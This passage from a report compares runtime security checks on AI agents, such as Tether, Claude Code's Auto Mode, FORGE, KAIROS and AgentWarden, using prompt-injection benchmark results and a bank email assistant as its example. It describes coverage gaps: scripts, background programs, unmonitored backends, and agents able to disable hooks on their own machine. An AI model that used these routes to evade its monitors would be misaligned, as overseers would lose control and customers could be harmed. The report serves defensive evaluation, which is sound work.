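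Sistla and colleagues estimate how often this limit matters. In 28.2% of runs from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other, a check would have to understand the content, for example to recognise malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. They conclude that no formal monitor can handle these runs. In another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, the agent used background programs or databases that Tether can't yet follow in detail. Tether can intercept these runs only by banning background programs and databases altogether, which would also stop harmless work. The perfect score on 344 hostile runs excludes both groups.

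They also tested a language-model check, which had the opposite weakness. Auto Mode, part of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reviews each command before it runs. It missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. On the same runs, it caught 91.6% of the hostile ones with its default rules and 89.2% when also given Tether's policy. Neither kind of check consistently raised fewer false alarms. With the policy, Auto Mode wrongly stopped 1.7% of harmless runs on one of the two benchmarks, compared with Tether's 5.0%, and 14.7% on the other, compared with Tether's 2.3%.

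A check near the model has access to the user's request, the conversation and the wording of the answer, but an agent may have ways to act that avoid it. A check near the effect covers many routes because they all need the same file or connection, but it receives a stream of bytes instead of a sentence. The bank should therefore enforce its list of confirmed addresses at the mail server, where scripts and tool calls go through the same check. It should judge whether an email is misleading where the conversation is available, and expect that check to make mistakes. KAIROS, described earlier, is an attempt to combine the two kinds of check.

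An outside observer can help find gaps in coverage by comparing the mail server's log with the proxy's, as in the coverage tests described earlier. This works only if the logs come from separate systems, because an agent that avoids the proxy also avoids its log.

### Why the figures don't give a ranking

Three of the systems have results on AgentDojo, which makes a direct comparison tempting:

| System | Agent's model | Attacks | Success without the system | Success with it |
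|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, provenance rules | GPT-4o | 949, run five times | 25.2% | 1.7% |
| KAIROS | GPT-4.1 | 629 | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| AgentWarden | DeepSeek-chat | 949 | 90.3% | 88.9% |

The three studies used different models and sets of attacks, and the success rate without any defence ranges from 25% to 90%, so their results aren't directly comparable. A model that obeys nearly all planted text leaves many more attacks for the check to stop. FORGE and KAIROS both cut successful attacks by over 90%, but the remaining success rates of 1.7% and 2.7% don't show which is harder to bypass.

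Results also depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if FORGE blocks them. When Palumbo and colleagues counted only attacks that took effect, the 1.7% fell to 0.8% on the same runs. Other studies leave out or add cases in ways that favour the system. Tether's 100% excludes runs that it can't interpret, and AgentWarden's 92% includes attacks that the model refused on its own.

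False alarms are just as hard to compare. Tether's 4.7% is the share of harmless runs with a wrong block, while FORGE reports a drop in completed tasks from 79.0% to 57.3% without the repeated request. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because some of those tasks may have failed after a correct block and some agents recover from a wrong one.

The reported delays also cover different things. FORGE's figure of under a millisecond covers only the decision, OATS's 67.6 milliseconds include starting a program, and AgentWarden's 340 milliseconds are an average over calls that mostly needed different amounts of checking. To rank the systems, a bank would have to run them all on the same assistant with the same attacks and count the emails that actually went out.

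### Grading a design's own limits

A supplier could at least disclose how strong its check is on each route. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a separate work from the study of the stop switch described earlier, proposes grades for this. The paper describes a system that keeps one kind of record for actions by many different agents, and it grades each way of connecting an agent by how deeply the system can intervene:

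| Connection | Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code built into the agent's software | Strong | Take part in the decision before the action |
| Hooks before and after each action | Strong | Intervene close to the tool call |
| Adapter that forwards session events | Moderate | Exercise partial control |
| Gateway | Moderate | Check requests at the boundary it guards |
| Bridge to a hosted agent platform | Selective | Act on the events that the platform chooses to forward |
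| Observer | Weak | Receive evidence after the action |

Without the grades, a customer might assume that every connected agent gets the same protection. The system also records whether an approval paused the action beforehand, a record arrived only afterwards, or the agent's own platform or another control system was in charge. If the bank's hosted assistant reports an email only after sending it, the email isn't recorded as one that a reviewer could have stopped.

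But Wang assigns the grades from the design of each connection, without measuring coverage, and calls this kind of coverage a qualitative property to be disclosed. The paper's benchmark replays 24 scenarios on four types of agent platform, 96 runs in all, and checks whether the system picks the right response, such as allowing an action or requiring approval. The system did so in every run, but this doesn't show whether a "strong" connection intercepts every action or how often a "moderate" one misses something. Wang also withholds the scenarios and exact thresholds, so nobody else can repeat the test.

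One measured figure does bear on coverage. For each action, the system compares the reports it expected with those it received:

completeness = (expected reports received) / (reports expected).

If the bank expects four reports (before the model reads the input, before the tool call, after the tool call, and before the answer) and a hosted platform sends only the third, completeness is 1/4. Completeness averaged 0.516 in Wang's benchmark, which Wang attributes to the deliberate mix of strong and weak connections. But the calculation covers only actions that the system has on record. A command that runs through an unmonitored local backend has no record, so it wouldn't lower the average.

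The grades also don't account for who can switch the check off. Wang's scale rates hooks "strong", yet Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with access to the same machine could disable theirs. It rates a gateway only "moderate", although an agent may be unable to alter it. The scale has no separate grade for a check at the operating-system boundary.

The bank could ask suppliers for test results on each route instead of a single adjective. For example, a supplier might report that its check stopped all 50 harmless test markers sent through the email function and none of the 50 sent from scripts, and that only the bank's administrators can turn it off. From those results, the bank would know to forbid scripts, or to put another check at the mail server, before it connects the assistant to customers' accounts.
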